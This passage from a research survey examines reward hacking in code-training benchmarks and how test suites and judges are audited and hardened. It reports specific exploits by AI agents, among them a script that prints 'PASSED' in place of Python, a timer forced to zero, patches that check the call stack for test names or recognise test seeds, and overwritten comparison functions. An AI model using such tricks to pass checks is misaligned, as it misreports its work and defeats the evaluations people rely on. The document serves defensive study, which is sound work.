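| Deliberately wrong solutions must fail | Applies; the simplest is an empty patch |
| Hacks become new tests | Applies, if the issue requires the behaviour they test |
| Validators reject illegal inputs | Hard to apply, because issues seldom define the legal inputs |
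| Checkers accept every correct answer | The tests themselves must accept every correct patch |
| The judge runs apart from the program | Applies, by testing the patch in a fresh copy of the environment |

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that the reference patch passes and an empty patch fails on all 642 tasks of the revised benchmark. It also copies only the agent's patch into a clean environment for testing, instead of running the tests in the environment the agent had just used. Previously, an agent could earn full marks without editing any source code by replacing Python with a script that printed "PASSED". The change also defeated agents that had faked software libraries they could not download.

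### How many tasks accept a wrong patch

A new repair task has no collection of wrong patches, so an auditor has to produce some. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model write them. In this audit, a task is hackable if its tests accept a patch that behaves differently from the reference patch.

The 49 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that professional developers had screened for OpenAI. For each task, the attacking model saw the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, which it was not supposed to copy. It proposed up to three patches. If one passed the tests, Rajan compared its text with the reference patch. If they differed, another model wrote a short program, called a probe, to run the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and compare the results with those of the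 reference patch.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs. Some of the patches are plain special-casing. One, for the web framework Django, returns the literal text "memoryview" whenever it receives a memoryview, a Python object that gives access to stored data. Another searches the call stack for the names of two tests and behaves correctly only if it finds one.

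The tests were the same in every row of the table, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. A low rate may mean only that the attacker was weak. A strong enough attacker would probably find a wrong patch that passes the tests for nearly every task. Repeating the attack also finds more hackable tasks. Each run of Sonnet 5.5 found 28 or 29, but the three runs together found 35.

Comparing passing patches with the reference patch also keeps the audit from counting correct fixes as hacks. The first version of the audit reported that 14 tasks (28.6%) were hackable, but on three of them the only passing patches were the reference fix itself. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference patch, 28 of its 91 passing patches still matched it. The model may have memorised some of these fixes, and when a bug needs only a one-line repair, repairing it may be the easiest way to pass.

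A patch can behave differently from the reference patch and still be correct. In another Django task, the reference patch handles any empty collection, while one supposed exploit handles only an empty list, the only case the issue mentions. The right-hand column of the table is therefore the safer estimate of how many tasks accept a patch that doesn't do what the issue asked. The sample also covers only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

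Hackable tasks don't necessarily inflate benchmark scores by much. Across 134 published sets of results, the average solve rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of that gap seems to reflect how easy the tasks are to pass by any means, since all 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked were among the 32 for which it found any passing patch.

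### Wrong fixes in training data

Rajan also examined patches that had already served as training data, because a model in training mostly tries to solve the task, whereas an attacker writes wrong patches on purpose. The SWE-smith team, which built a collection of repair tasks, had released 5,016 successful attempts that it used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B. The model learned by imitating these attempts instead of by reinforcement learning, but the tests still determined which attempts it imitated.

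The audit covered 873 patches whose text differed from the reference patch, no more than one per task:

- 530 (60.7%) gave a different result from the reference patch on at least one input.
- 169 (19.4%) did so on an input that the issue describes.
- A model judged 60 (6.9%) to be wrong fixes.

Of the other patches in the 19.4%, the model classified 91 as harmless, often because they differed only in ordering or formatting, and 18 as unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the trained patch followed the issue more closely than the reference patch did. No person made any of these judgments. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 wrong fixes and added 32 more, so the rate is 6.4% counting only the patches both models classified as wrong and 10.5% counting those either did. The rate among all successful attempts is probably a little lower, because about 7% of the patches that Rajan extracted matched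 the reference exactly and were not among the 873.

Some of the wrong fixes look careless, such as one that loads only 400 of 589 components. Others look like hacks, including a patch that recognises the random seeds the tests use and returns answers from a stored table.

The same method found that 5.4% of 485 patches from R2E-Gym, another training set, were wrong fixes, as were 2.3% of 384 patches from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. These rates are much lower than the share of tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack, as expected, since most of the models that wrote these patches were not told to cheat. The rates also describe particular models at one time, and a policy that has discovered a hack that earns reward could have a much higher rate.

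### A new test has to be run

Once an auditor has found a wrong patch, the natural repair is to add a test that rejects it. Language models can write such tests quickly, but most of their first attempts are faulty. In Rajan's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 111 tests for tasks that seemed to need repair. Of the 105 that gave a clear result on the reference patch, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. One checked that a function decoded special characters, when its job is to encode them. Another supplied the same argument twice, which Python doesn't allow.

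Many trainers would ask another model to review the tests. Rajan did this too, in four versions of the experiment, and then ran every reviewed test on both the reference patch and the wrong patch it was meant to reject. The reviewing model approved a test 92 times:

| Result of running the approved test | Number |
|---|---|
| Passes the reference patch and fails the wrong patch | 31 |
| Fails the reference patch | 14 |
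| Passes both patches | 16 |
| Could not be decided | 31 |

Running the tests could confirm or refute 61 of the approvals, and 30 of those were wrong. All 14 tests that failed the reference patch came from the one version that didn't first run tests on that patch. Adding that step eliminated these failures, but 16 of the 42 such approvals in the other three versions were still wrong because the tests passed the incorrect patch.

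A new test must therefore be run on both patches, and it must pass the reference patch and fail the wrong one. In the version without the reference check, the reviewing model reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

The software that runs an audit can have faults. One of Rajan's scripts applied only the parts of a patch that fit, then ran the tests without reporting an error. Another part of the system read the wrong file, so it wrote tests against 20 patches, 19 of which differed from the ones the audit had confirmed. These faults affected the first version of the audit, which claimed repairs for 9 of 11 tasks.

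With both checks in place, the method works well. Rajan later extended the search of the SWE-smith data to 324 wrong fixes and produced a working test for 290 of them. But the rule only guarantees that a test rejects one wrong patch, not that it accepts correct patches other than the reference. For example, the Pylint test that requires a function called `get_annotation` satisfies the rule because it passes the reference patch and fails an empty one.

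### Loops of attack and repair

Fixing one weakness may leave others open, so some researchers alternate attacks and repairs automatically. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, used three roles:

1. A hacker tries to pass without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, a fixer changes the judge to reject that attack.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the system discards the change.

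The loop then repeats against the repaired judge. It resembles the hacking phase of a contest, except that the attacks often target the judge itself. In KernelBench, for example, a program for a graphics processor must be correct and fast. An agent can replace Python's timer with one that always returns zero, which makes any program appear infinitely fast. The fixer can move the timing to a separate process that the agent's program can't alter.

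Before building the loop, Zhong and colleagues searched 1,968 command-line tasks and found 323 (16%) that leading models could pass by cheating. They then used a weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, to harden KernelBench, and attacked the result with a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stronger model's success rate fell from 76% to 0%. On 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of varied command-line work, it fell from 39% to 17%. KernelBench was easier to protect because all its tasks share one judge, so a repair for one task also protects the others.

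The KernelBench experiment also shows why the solver matters. To save computation, the researchers replaced the solver with the reference solution. The task instructions recommend a standard function for loading custom code, but the reference solution never uses it, so that solution still passed after the fixer blocked the function. By the end, the judge rejected every attack in the evaluation, but also every honest attempt. After a further repair relaxed two of the defences, the judge accepted 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Claude Opus 4.7's, and still rejected all the attacks.

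Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, developed the method further. They first moved the judge into a separate sandbox and copied only the agent's output files into it. Then they ran the loop with GPT-5.6-Luna, a relatively weak model, and let its hacker read the judge's code to make up for its lack of skill. These are the success rates of a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks:

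| Type of attempt | Original judge | After separation | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with hints from published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the judge's code visible | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation alone accounts for more than two-thirds of the fall from 69.9% to 12.1%, which supports the contest practice of keeping the program away from the judge. It hardly helps when the attacker can read the judge's code, and 63.1% of attacks still succeed in that case even after the full loop. A policy doesn't normally see this code, but over many rollouts it can learn something about what the judge rewards. The 12.1% is encouraging, but the rate could be higher in a long training run, and Zeng and colleagues did not train a policy on the hardened tasks.

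A task to repair the astronomy library Astropy shows the benefit of repeated rounds of attack and repair. At first the judge copied the agent's whole project folder, including any tests the agent had altered, so the fixer limited the copy to the one file that needed repair. The hacker then disabled a comparison function in the numerical library NumPy. The fixer wrote its own comparison function, and the hacker overwrote it. Finally, the fixer put the comparisons directly into the tests. When the researchers instead collected attacks first and made a single repair, the judge still relied on the NumPy function. Opus 5, which could see the judge's code, beat the single-repair version in all three attempts and the version from repeated rounds in none.

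The later system also does more to avoid rejecting honest solutions. Each proposed change must pass a review, and the changed test suite must accept a stored collection of correct solutions and a new solution by a model that hasn't seen the earlier ones. With these checks, 91.2% of Opus 5's honest attempts passed, compared with 71.2% without them. In one task, the new solution caught a problem that the 11 stored solutions had missed. The changed test suite accepted all 11 but rejected the new one because the suite no longer copied a file that the new solution needed.

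### Corrupting the reference's own output

Some tasks ask for data instead of code, such as a fitted curve or a reconstructed map. The judge then needs a checker, and an auditor can test that checker without an attacker. Rajan damaged the reference solution's outputs in known ways, such as scaling the numbers, adding noise, shuffling rows and replacing values with NaN ("not a number"), then submitted them to the judge. This applies the idea behind mutation scores to outputs instead of programs, and it needs no language model.

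Rajan submitted 780 damaged outputs across 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science. The judges for five tasks accepted at least one clearly wrong output. One judge checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it gave full marks when every location in the table was NaN. Another accepted a map after all its values had been multiplied by 1.34.

An agent told to cheat had scored zero on all 61 tasks it finished in this benchmark, including four of these five. An attacker looks for an easy way to produce output the judge will accept, whereas corrupting the reference's output starts from an answer that was hard to obtain and tests how much of it the judge checks. Both methods are useful, but the gaps found by corrupting the output matter less for a policy that can't get near the right answer. Fixing them can also require expert knowledge. Rajan did not repair the judge for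 the map because someone in the field would have to decide how much error to allow.

### Why TestJack rejects so many more patches

In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the highest estimates of wrong passes. They audited 4,487 passing attempts by leading models on five benchmarks and rejected 1,545, or 34.4%. The rejection rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, a benchmark whose makers wrote their own tests to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from projects.

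For each submitted patch, an agent breaks the task's instructions into separate requirements and looks for any the patch may violate. It writes a test for each suspected fault and keeps the test only if the reference patch passes and the submitted patch fails. A reviewing model then checks the test against the instructions alone and rejects it if it requires anything they don't include. The submitted patch is rejected if at least one test remains after this review.

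One task required compressed data to be smaller than a baseline, and the official test compared only the sizes. In a rejected attempt, the agent's program cut bytes off the end of the compressed file until it was small enough, which made it impossible to decompress.

Rajan examined 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches and confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong, whereas Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% in their audit. The two audits used different models and attempts, and Rajan's covered only 103 tasks from a later version of the benchmark, but most of the gap probably comes from how the auditors judged which differences mattered. In Rajan's audit, 542 patches (40.3%) gave a different result from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions, which is close to Yao and colleagues' rejection rate. Rajan then kept only the 47 patches that two models agreed were wrong. A stricter review confirmed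 12 of these as wrong, found 20 harmless and left 15 undecided.

The true figure for DeepSWE presumably lies between 0.9% and 43.5%, a range too wide to be very useful. Rajan calls the lower figure a lower bound. The higher one is believable if any patch that misses a requirement counts as wrong, because long tasks give an agent many chances to miss one. If a task has 20 untested requirements and an agent has a 97% chance of meeting each, it will miss at least one about 46% of the time. A contest would reject every such patch, but a trainer may not want to give the same zero reward to a patch that misses one unusual case and a patch that does nothing useful.

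Instructions also leave requirements unstated. If more than half of the models with passing attempts usually miss an unstated requirement, Yao and colleagues blame the instructions and don't reject patches for missing it. In one task, the instructions didn't mention file names containing a colon, and most patches couldn't write to such files, so this didn't count against them. The rule is sensible but can excuse a real fault. The researchers acknowledge that models may all neglect a clear requirement because the tests they trained on never rewarded meeting it.

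### Tests that reject correct patches

The opposite error, a false negative, may be just as common in repair tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details of implementation that the issue didn't specify, like the function name in the Pylint task.
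- In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the issue didn't mention. In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests covered three separate bugs and the issue described only one.
- The other 5.1% had various faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests make failure more likely. That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark, though the other tasks may have faults that the audit didn't look for.

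OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July, after a second audit. An automated review with a final human decision marked 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate panel of engineers marked 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. These include tasks whose tests were too weak, which was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the automated review.

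In training, an over-strict test penalises correct patches that don't resemble the reference, as exact comparison did in the topological-sort example. It can also reward a model for what it remembers about the project. For example, one Django task requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that a later version had introduced the parameter. The task was one of 31 that the model solved although OpenAI considered them almost impossible.

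### When hardening makes this worse

Adding tests can only turn accepted patches into rejected ones, so it can never reduce false negatives. How much it increases them depends largely on which patches the new tests are required to accept.

The risk of new tests rejecting correct patches is greatest when the reference patch is the only correct example. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens SWE-bench by adding tests that target deliberately faulty patches and code the old tests don't run, and it tries to keep these tests independent of the reference patch's particular choices. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the SWE-ABS researchers still found, on inspection, that new tests for 53 of 500 tasks were tied to the reference. They revised or removed those tests. The final suite rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, but that count alone doesn't establish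 how many of the rejected patches were incorrect.

A test written for one patch can also wrongly reject other patches. To save money, Yao and colleagues audited a few attempts at each task and ran the resulting tests on all the others. This caught 72.4% of the patches that the full audit had rejected, at 15.4% of the cost, but about half of the patches it rejected had passed the full audit. Some of these may be wrong in ways the full audit missed, though the researchers mainly blame vague instructions. Codeforces and UOJ can safely run each hack against everyone's program because the problem statement specifies which inputs are legal. A trainer who hardens a repair task also has to run each test on every patch, including patches that don't exist yet, but the issue may not specify whether the tested behaviour is required.

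Whether hardening the tests is worth the loss of correct patches also depends on how often the policy cheats. On Terminal-Bench, the loop by Zhong and colleagues reduced the share of honest attempts that passed from 76.1% to 65.2%, a loss of about one in seven. Suppose that 7 of every 100 accepted patches are wrong, as in the SWE-smith data, and that hardening removes all of them. At the same rate of loss, it also removes 13 correct patches. If the policy has learned a hack and 80 of the 100 are wrong, hardening removes all 80 and only 3 correct ones. A trainer who has seen no sign of hacking therefore has more reason to insist on the later system's checks, which lowered Opus 5's honest success rate by about two points.

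Sometimes it is better to repair a task's instructions than its tests. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the 200 tasks that automated audits had flagged. If a test required behaviour that the instructions left out, they added it to the instructions. If the test was at fault, they normally discarded the task. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then had to write a passing solution from the new instructions alone. In one task, the tests required the application name "Sample", but the old instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". No agent had solved the task before the repair, and all five systems solved it afterwards.

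This repair dealt mainly with unfair tests. The engineers wrote almost no new tests, and the team discarded 33 tasks whose existing tests were too weak. When Rajan used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 of the remaining tasks, the tests for 23 of them accepted a wrong patch. One of those patches implements a security option that should reject untrusted arguments, but the patch rejects only the two that appear in the tests.

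## What weak tests do to a model in training

Stronger tests are worth their cost in training only if they change what the model learns. An audit such as Rajan's shows which wrong patches pass, but not what happens to a model that trains on those tasks. The case for stronger tests usually runs like this:

1. Test suites accept some wrong programs.
2. Training makes rewarded programs more likely.
3. Weak tests therefore teach a model to write wrong programs.
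4. Stronger tests therefore produce a better model.

Test suites are widely known to accept wrong programs. Whether this teaches a model to reward hack depends on how much of the reward goes to those programs and whether the model can repeat what got them accepted.

### How much of the reward goes to wrong programs

The precision of a test suite, meaning the share of accepted programs that are correct, falls as correct programs become rarer. To see how fast, let q be the share of a model's programs that are correct, and f the chance that a wrong program passes. Suppose for simplicity that the tests accept every correct program. Then a share q of all programs are correct and pass, and a share f(1 − q) are wrong and pass. Precision is therefore

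q / (q + f(1 − q))

If the tests pass 5% of wrong programs, 97% of the passing programs are correct for a model that solves 60% of its problems, but only 29% are correct for a model that solves 2%.

The same pattern appears on real contest problems. *HARDTESTGEN* collected programs that language models wrote for 1,253 problems from Codeforces and AtCoder, and got the true verdicts by submitting them to Codeforces or running AtCoder's official tests. The table shows what share of the programs accepted by the TACO collection's tests, and by the new tests, were correct.

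| Problems | Tests | Programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Programs by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest level | TACO | 96.4% | 99.8% |
| Easiest level | *HARDTESTGEN* | 95.2% | 99.2% |
| Hardest levels | TACO | 17.8% | 63.3% |
| Hardest levels | *HARDTESTGEN* | 55.9% | 82.4% |

The new tests roughly tripled the figure for the weaker model on the hardest problems but made no useful difference on the easiest. Part of the reason is that TACO's small inputs seldom catch slow programs. Among the models' wrong programs, 30.0% ran out of time, compared with 14.9% of wrong programs written by people.

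When a model has a low solve rate, weak tests can also mean that every rewarded program in a group of rollouts is wrong. If a model solves 2% of its problems, 5% of wrong programs pass the tests (f = 0.05), and attempts are independent, a group of eight has a 44% chance of containing at least one pass. In about two-thirds of the groups with a pass, every passing program is wrong. This almost never happens for the model that solves 60%.

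### Why a rewarded program may not take over

Suppose four programs in a group of eight pass the tests, but three of those four are wrong. GRPO gives all four the same advantage, +1.00, so the update does not favour the correct program over the three wrong ones.

Three-quarters of the positive advantage in this group goes to wrong programs, but that does not settle what the model will write at the end of training, because accepted programs compete with one another. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when the wrong ones gain ground. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the general name for training on automatic checks.) They treat training as a smooth climb towards higher reward, and assume that the judge never rejects a correct answer. The share of answers that pass can then only rise. Let h be the share of accepted answers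 that are wrong. It grows if and only if

(s_W − s_C)·(s_C − s_R) + h‖s_W − s_C‖² > 0

where s_C, s_W and s_R are the directions in which the model's parameters must move to make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers more likely. The part before the plus sign is a side effect: it is positive if learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also favours the wrong answers that pass. The part after it is never negative, and it grows with h because wrong answers that already earn much of the reward also attract much of the reinforcement.

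The simplest case has only three possible programs, one of each kind, and the model can adjust its preference for each separately. The side effect then equals −1 and the squared distance equals 2, so the condition becomes h > 1/2. Of the two accepted programs, the one that is already more common increases its share. Wrong programs make up 3% of accepted programs at a solve rate of 60%, so their share would shrink, but they make up 71% at a solve rate of 2%, so their share would grow.

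A real model can write a vast number of programs, and each update affects many of them at once, so the threshold of one half is unreliable. But the simple case suggests that variety among the wrong programs matters. If they all differ, each gets little reinforcement, even when together they outnumber the correct ones.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone cannot reveal wrong answers that the judge accepted if the judge's verdicts are its only information about correctness, because the rewards would look the same if every accepted answer were right. To detect these errors, someone has to use outside information, such as by reading the programs or running further tests. In their language-model experiment, reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on true verdicts for a sample of accepted answers reversed the trend.

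### Errors that average out and errors that repeat

Suppose two judges each accept 5% of the wrong programs a model writes, and each accepted program earns a reward of 1. The first judge errs at random, so any wrong program has a 5% chance of passing each time and earns 0.05 on average, far less than the 1 a correct program earns. The second always accepts the same wrong programs, so those earn 1 every time. A test suite is normally the second kind of judge, because a program whose bug the tests miss will pass every time.

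Most theory about noisy rewards describes the random judge. If it accepts wrong programs at rate f and rejects correct ones at rate m, the average reward is f for a wrong program and 1 − m for a correct one. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so learning depends on the difference,

J = 1 − f − m

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) predicts that the model improves if J is above zero, learns nothing if it is zero and gets worse if it is below zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that the first paper's experiments on code agreed with this prediction. The kind of error also had some effect. At J = 0.3, the model scored 14.6 with a judge that mostly erred by accepting wrong programs and 16.0 with one that mostly erred by rejecting correct programs. With no added errors, it scored 20.8.

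J can be misleading because it is an average over all wrong programs. The judge with repeated errors has a J of 0.95, but some wrong programs always pass it. If you compare a correct program only with one of those, J is 0, and further training on the same verdicts will not separate them.

Random errors in rewards can do surprisingly little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and corrupted some of the rewards. In the main experiment, they flipped each group of rewards with probability p, replacing every reward r in the group with 1 − r. A flip reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the original. With p = 0.2, it is 40% smaller but has the same sign.

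The average score stayed within 1 point of the uncorrupted runs at corruption rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, then fell substantially at 40%. These estimates are quite uncertain, with the interval at 20% running from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. Corrupting individual rollouts did more damage than corrupting whole groups. At a rate of 10%, it lowered the final score from 0.884 to 0.863, though the 0.863 comes from only two runs. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, and they state that their experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

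*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that a judge's real errors cluster within groups, although differences in prompt difficulty may explain part of this. A correction based only on the judge's overall error rate may miss the clustering.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated errors by training models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with a deliberately flawed judge. Random errors and some systematic rejections of correct answers delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. For example, when the judge rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to reply in Chinese and then improved as usual.

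Accepting wrong answers did more harm. In some runs, the judge accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that a model got stuck at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and ended at 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% under a correct judge. The model trained with "Certainly" mostly added the word to valid arithmetic. The model trained with "python" wrote code that it could not run and then made up the output.

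Egashira and colleagues trace the difference to how often the rewarded pattern appears at the start and whether answers that contain it tend to be better than average. The judge's initial error rate is a poor predictor of how training turns out. When the judge accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one, learning stalled. When it accepted near misses on only one side, it made fewer errors at first, but the model ended up worse, probably because it learned to guess consistently high or low.

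A model has much more to gain by learning a trick that earns reward on every problem, such as using the word "python", than by learning a gap in one programming problem's tests, which usually helps only on that problem. Replacing the function that runs the tests also works on every problem, which helps explain why that hack spread to most of the rollouts in the LeetCode experiments. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar case with logic puzzles. A model had to find a general rule, but the judge checked only whether it labelled the given examples correctly. Trained models listed the labels instead of finding the rule, one of them on up to 74% of hard tasks.

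The survey concludes that the structure of an error matters more than its rate, and that the worst errors are wrong answers the policy can learn to produce. This fits these experiments but is hard to apply in advance. If nobody has seen a model exploit a flaw, the only reason may be that training was short or the model was weak.

### One model, the same problems, two test suites

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports the most careful experiment on ordinary gaps in tests. Each problem in the MBPP benchmark comes with about three tests, and MBPP+ adds about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained models on 250 of the problems with GRPO, using either the original tests or only the added ones for the reward and keeping everything else the same.

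The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, and Zhang repeated the design with a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Zhang trained each model five times per test suite, with different random seeds, for 400 steps per run. The final comparison used 292 other problems, always scored with extra tests.

Zhang preregistered the main analyses, committing to them before the relevant data existed. The central question was whether training on the weak tests would lower a model's score by 1.5 points or more, and it did not. The Qwen model trained on the extra tests finished 0.20 points ahead of the one trained on the weak tests, and the 95% upper confidence bound on its lead was 0.75 points. The bound was also below 1.5 points for the other two models.

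The total benefit of training was only about 2 points, which makes these numbers less reassuring. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that benefit, and the margin of 1.5 points was generous. Still, the best estimate is a loss of about a tenth of the benefit.

The two models' own training rewards gave a very different impression, making the one trained with weak tests look much better. Reward was 8.37 points higher under the original tests than under the extra tests, and about 15% of the programs rewarded by the original tests failed the extra tests.

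#### Where the undeserved reward went

Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each problem, ran those that passed the original tests on the extra tests, and recorded the share that failed. This audit took little compute and predicted which problems would produce false positives during training. Across 216 problems, the rank correlation between the audit and training results was 0.80, where 1 means identical rankings, and adjusting for difficulty barely changed it. On the 77 training problems that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of all false positives.

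A program can fail an extra test and still be correct, so Zhang audited all 2,821 recorded cases for the Qwen model, using written rules and a human decision for each problem. The audit classified 47.57% as truly wrong, with an uncertainty interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. The other cases had different faults, such as an extra test that rejected correct code or used an input the problem did not allow. An early version of the audit classified 68.84% as truly wrong, but that share fell as Zhang found more of these faults. The share classified as truly wrong was 45.37% for the DeepSeek model and 62.78% for the Llama model.

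If 15% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests and about half of those were wrong, roughly 93% of the rewarded programs were acceptable. The experiment is therefore much closer to the case of the model that solves 60% of its problems than to that of the model that solves 2%. Based on the calculation, we would expect a small effect.

The faults in the extra tests also complicate the comparison. Training with these tests removed reward from wrong programs but also withheld it from some correct ones, which may have offset part of the benefit. The scoring, however, might have favored the models trained with the extra tests, since the final problems used tests of the same kind.

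#### Selection or learning

Zhang found little sign that the model learned to look for gaps in weak tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. On the problem that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 of the programs confirmed as wrong were different, and a search of the false positives found no signs of deliberate hacks.

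Zhang also applied the same filter to programs from the untrained models, keeping those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On 9 of 11 problems with persistent errors, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these programs as after training. The tests had evidently selected mistakes that the models already made. Zhang treats this explanation as exploratory because it was not part of the preregistered analysis.

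The models had some opportunity to learn worse habits. In 11.9% of the Qwen model's groups with at least one pass, every program that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, so all the positive advantage went to suspect programs. Yet such groups did not become more common. This may be partly because the reinforcement was spread over 55 different wrong programs, which would do little to make any one of them more likely.

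Four hundred steps may be too few for reward hacking to develop, so Zhang ran the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800, with three new runs per test suite. The share of groups in which only suspect programs passed still did not grow. This is good evidence against growth over that period for the DeepSeek model. The evidence for Llama is weaker because the statistical test had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four percentage points over the full run.

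The one hint of local damage came from 47 held-out problems whose original tests were weak, where the Qwen model trained on the extra tests was 1.60 points ahead. But the DeepSeek model was 1.39 points behind on such problems, so the hint may be only chance.

All of these results come from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, working on short problems they often solve. They provide little evidence about how a stronger model would behave on contest problems it can barely solve, or how an agent would behave if it could access its judge. Zhang makes no claim beyond the tested scale.

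### Harder contest problems

If weak tests do more damage when correct programs are rare, the effect should be larger on contest problems. *HARDTESTGEN* compared its tests with TACO's by training Qwen3-4B on the same set of about 5,000 problems, using GRPO and an all-or-nothing reward. In a separate experiment, it trained the model to imitate its own earlier programs, using one program for each of 4,989 problems. This was either a program that the new tests accepted, one that they rejected, or one chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of 105 LiveCodeBench problems that the model solved in one attempt and in up to ten.

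| Training | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.48 | 56.19 |
| Reinforcement learning, TACO's tests | 36.95 | 57.14 |
| Reinforcement learning, new tests | 39.42 | 64.76 |
| Imitating rejected programs | 34.00 | 54.92 |
| Imitating random programs | 32.75 | 57.14 |
| Imitating accepted programs | 36.00 | 60.00 |

Reinforcement learning with TACO's tests left the model slightly worse at solving problems in one attempt than before training. Training with the new tests improved it, but by only about one problem out of 105. The two trained models differed by 2.5 percentage points with one attempt (fewer than three problems) and 7.6 with ten attempts (eight problems). The larger gap is more persuasive, but 105 problems is a small set.

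Every version of imitation lowered the score for one attempt but, oddly, imitating only rejected programs lowered it less than imitating a random mixture. If wrong examples simply taught the model to write wrong programs, the mixture should have scored between the accepted-only and rejected-only versions, as it did with ten attempts. The differences for one attempt may therefore be due more to chance, or to how imitation changed the model's writing, than to how many examples were correct.

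The two test sets in the reinforcement-learning comparison differed both in how often they accepted wrong programs and in how often they rejected correct ones. TACO's tests rejected about 21% of the correct programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, compared with 8% for the new tests, so some of the gain may come from rewarding correct programs that TACO's tests would have failed. The gains from *CodeContests+*, *EvolveCoder* and *Code-A1* were no larger.

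### Repair tasks with known gaps

Gupta and Joshi's survey of work up to September 2026 found no study that trained agents on tasks with faulty judges. Liu, Wang and colleagues published one the following month, *Arctic-SWE* (2026). They gathered 17,861 software repair tasks on which the project's own fix passed the tests and the unrepaired code failed. A language model then wrote plausible but wrong patches from the issue and ran the tests on them. On 5,351 tasks (30%), such a patch earned full reward.

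The researchers strengthened the tests for most of these tasks. The reference patch still had to pass, and each new check had to follow from the issue or from established public behaviour. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B twice on 4,889 of the tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones, keeping the issues, code and reference patches the same.

Training on the stronger tests produced a clearly better model. After 200 steps, it solved 59.1% of the 483 problems used from SWE-bench Verified. The model trained on the original tests scored no higher than 55.5% at any checkpoint up to step 350. That is a difference of at least 3.6 points, or about 17 problems. The model trained on the stronger tests was ahead at every step where the researchers compared the two.

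Liu and colleagues' result is the best evidence so far that stronger tests can make a substantial difference, but it comes from a favourable case, because all 4,889 tasks had tests that accepted a known wrong patch. By contrast, the audit in Zhang's experiment flagged fewer than a third of the training problems. A trainer whose tasks are mostly sound should expect a smaller gain than Liu and colleagues found.

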